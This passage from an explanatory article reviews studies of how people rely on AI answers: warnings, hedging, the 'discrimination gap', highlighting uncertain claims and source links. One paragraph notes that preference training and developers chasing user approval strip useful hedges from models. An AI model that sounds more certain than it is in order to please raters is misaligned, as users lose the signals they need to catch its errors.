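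Partway through, the researchers lowered the advice's accuracy from 90% to 75%, then to 60% and 45%, before raising it again. According to the paper's results and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose, although its abstract states the opposite. Neither changed substantially at the first step, when the error rate rose from 10% to 25%. If people barely react to a change of that size, they are unlikely to notice a chatbot's error rate going from 1% to 2%. Trust stayed lower after the advice improved, but participants went back to using it as before.

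Other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that people were less likely to take on an AI's biased judgments if they had been warned about errors. In one of its experiments, 93% of the warned group reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. Peters and Scharlau also cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced overreliance, and another in which a disclaimer shown only at the start did not change people's attitudes.

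When errors are rare, a general warning has limited value because it applies equally to every answer. It can persuade people to check more, but it doesn't help them choose what to check.

### Do models sound unsure when they are wrong?

A hedge, such as "I think" or "it might be", could direct users' attention to doubtful answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models hedge in the right places without being asked. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and had two people rate the wording of the answers.

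The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a reader compared a random wrong answer with a random right one and picked the less certain-sounding one as wrong, guessing when both sounded equally sure, the reader would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing alone.

The researchers also asked each question with a key detail removed, such as Geronimo's name from a question about which tribe he led. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. More than half of the answers they did give were wrong, yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27% versus 22%, a difference that could be due to chance). All five models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so models that reason at length may do better.

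Weak hedges become even less useful as errors become rarer. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate hedged its wrong and right answers as often as these models did. In 10,000 answers, it would hedge about 25 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,099 of the 9,900 right ones, so only 2.2% of the hedged answers would be wrong. In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 5%, so even the hedged answers would not be worth checking.

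In that example, a hedged answer would be worth checking only if the model hedged wrong answers at least 5.2 times as often as right ones. The five models hedged wrong answers only 2.2 times as often. An accurate model therefore needs to hedge very few of its right answers, or users will learn that its hedges rarely indicate an error.

### How do people respond to doubt?

People do pay attention to wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often participants relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

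| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Such strong reactions are useful only if the wording matches the model's chance of being right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

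Participants who read the models' usual explanations rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one in only 59% to 60% of random pairs. The models' internal confidence ranked 75% to 78% of such pairs correctly. Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), calls this difference the "discrimination gap". Much of the information needed to spot errors was in the models but did not reach the reader. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

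The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, so realising that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

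Expressions of doubt may help more when people can check other sources. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

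| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Did their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Intention to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People without AI did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, and they spent less time per question than people who saw answers without hedges (1.6 minutes versus 2.1).

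The researchers in this experiment attached hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the hedges did not signal error. They helped by making people rely less on a source that was wrong half the time. Participants who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate when an answer was hedged (76%) as when it was not (74%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. With a search engine that was right 99% of the time, the same drop in reliance would mostly affect correct answers, and any gain in accuracy would be tiny at best.

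### What does doubt cost?

In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, even though they had answered more questions correctly. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A developer who judges a model by how much people like it would have a reason to remove useful hedges. Preference training similarly discourages them, because raters dislike them.

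False alarms also create work. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes an AI that checks whether a bottle contains the right pills. Pharmacists trusted it less after it rejected a correctly filled bottle, and in a real pharmacy they would have had to inspect that bottle again. One pharmacist still preferred too many warnings to a missed error. Showing the AI's uncertainty also helped, because pharmacists' trust then depended more on the current case and less on earlier ones.

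When a model refuses to answer, the user has to spend time finding the answer elsewhere. In the car experiment, conventional search took 1.8 minutes longer per decision than AI search. Sending users to a search engine would have wasted that time on the easy pairs, where both tools did equally well, but it would have raised the chance of a right decision on the fifth pair from 47% to 93%. Training a model to abstain is therefore worthwhile if it declines mostly questions it would get wrong and the user has a better source to turn to. Web search is not always a better source, as the health questions about antioxidants and traction show.

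### Highlighting doubtful passages and adding links

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show readers which claims to check. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked individual measurements instead. Their tool, this time based on GPT-3, highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. One group also saw the other measurements highlighted in green.

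On the task where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting made the right choice, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who began that task with a single complex question, about half of those with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with about a fifth on an earlier task where the answer was right. Highlighting did not significantly lower people's ratings of the tool, unlike first-person hedges in the medical experiment.

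The test conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers made the first answer to the difficult question unreliable and had later answers draw on the correct measurements, so asking a second question usually solved the problem. Even then, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose wrongly.

Links to sources are more common in current products, but people often don't open them. In the medical experiment, participants clicked a link for roughly a third of the answers but reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have read only the titles; one participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer. In the study of 199 people with a search button, links supplied by the chatbot made up just 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

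None of these experiments compared links with highlighting, and the two could work together. Highlighting can show a reader which claim to check, and a link beside that claim can make the check quicker. By the checking formula, halving the effort of a check halves the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. But highlighting based on a model's probabilities will miss a false claim the model rates as highly probable, and a link will reveal the error only if the reader opens it.
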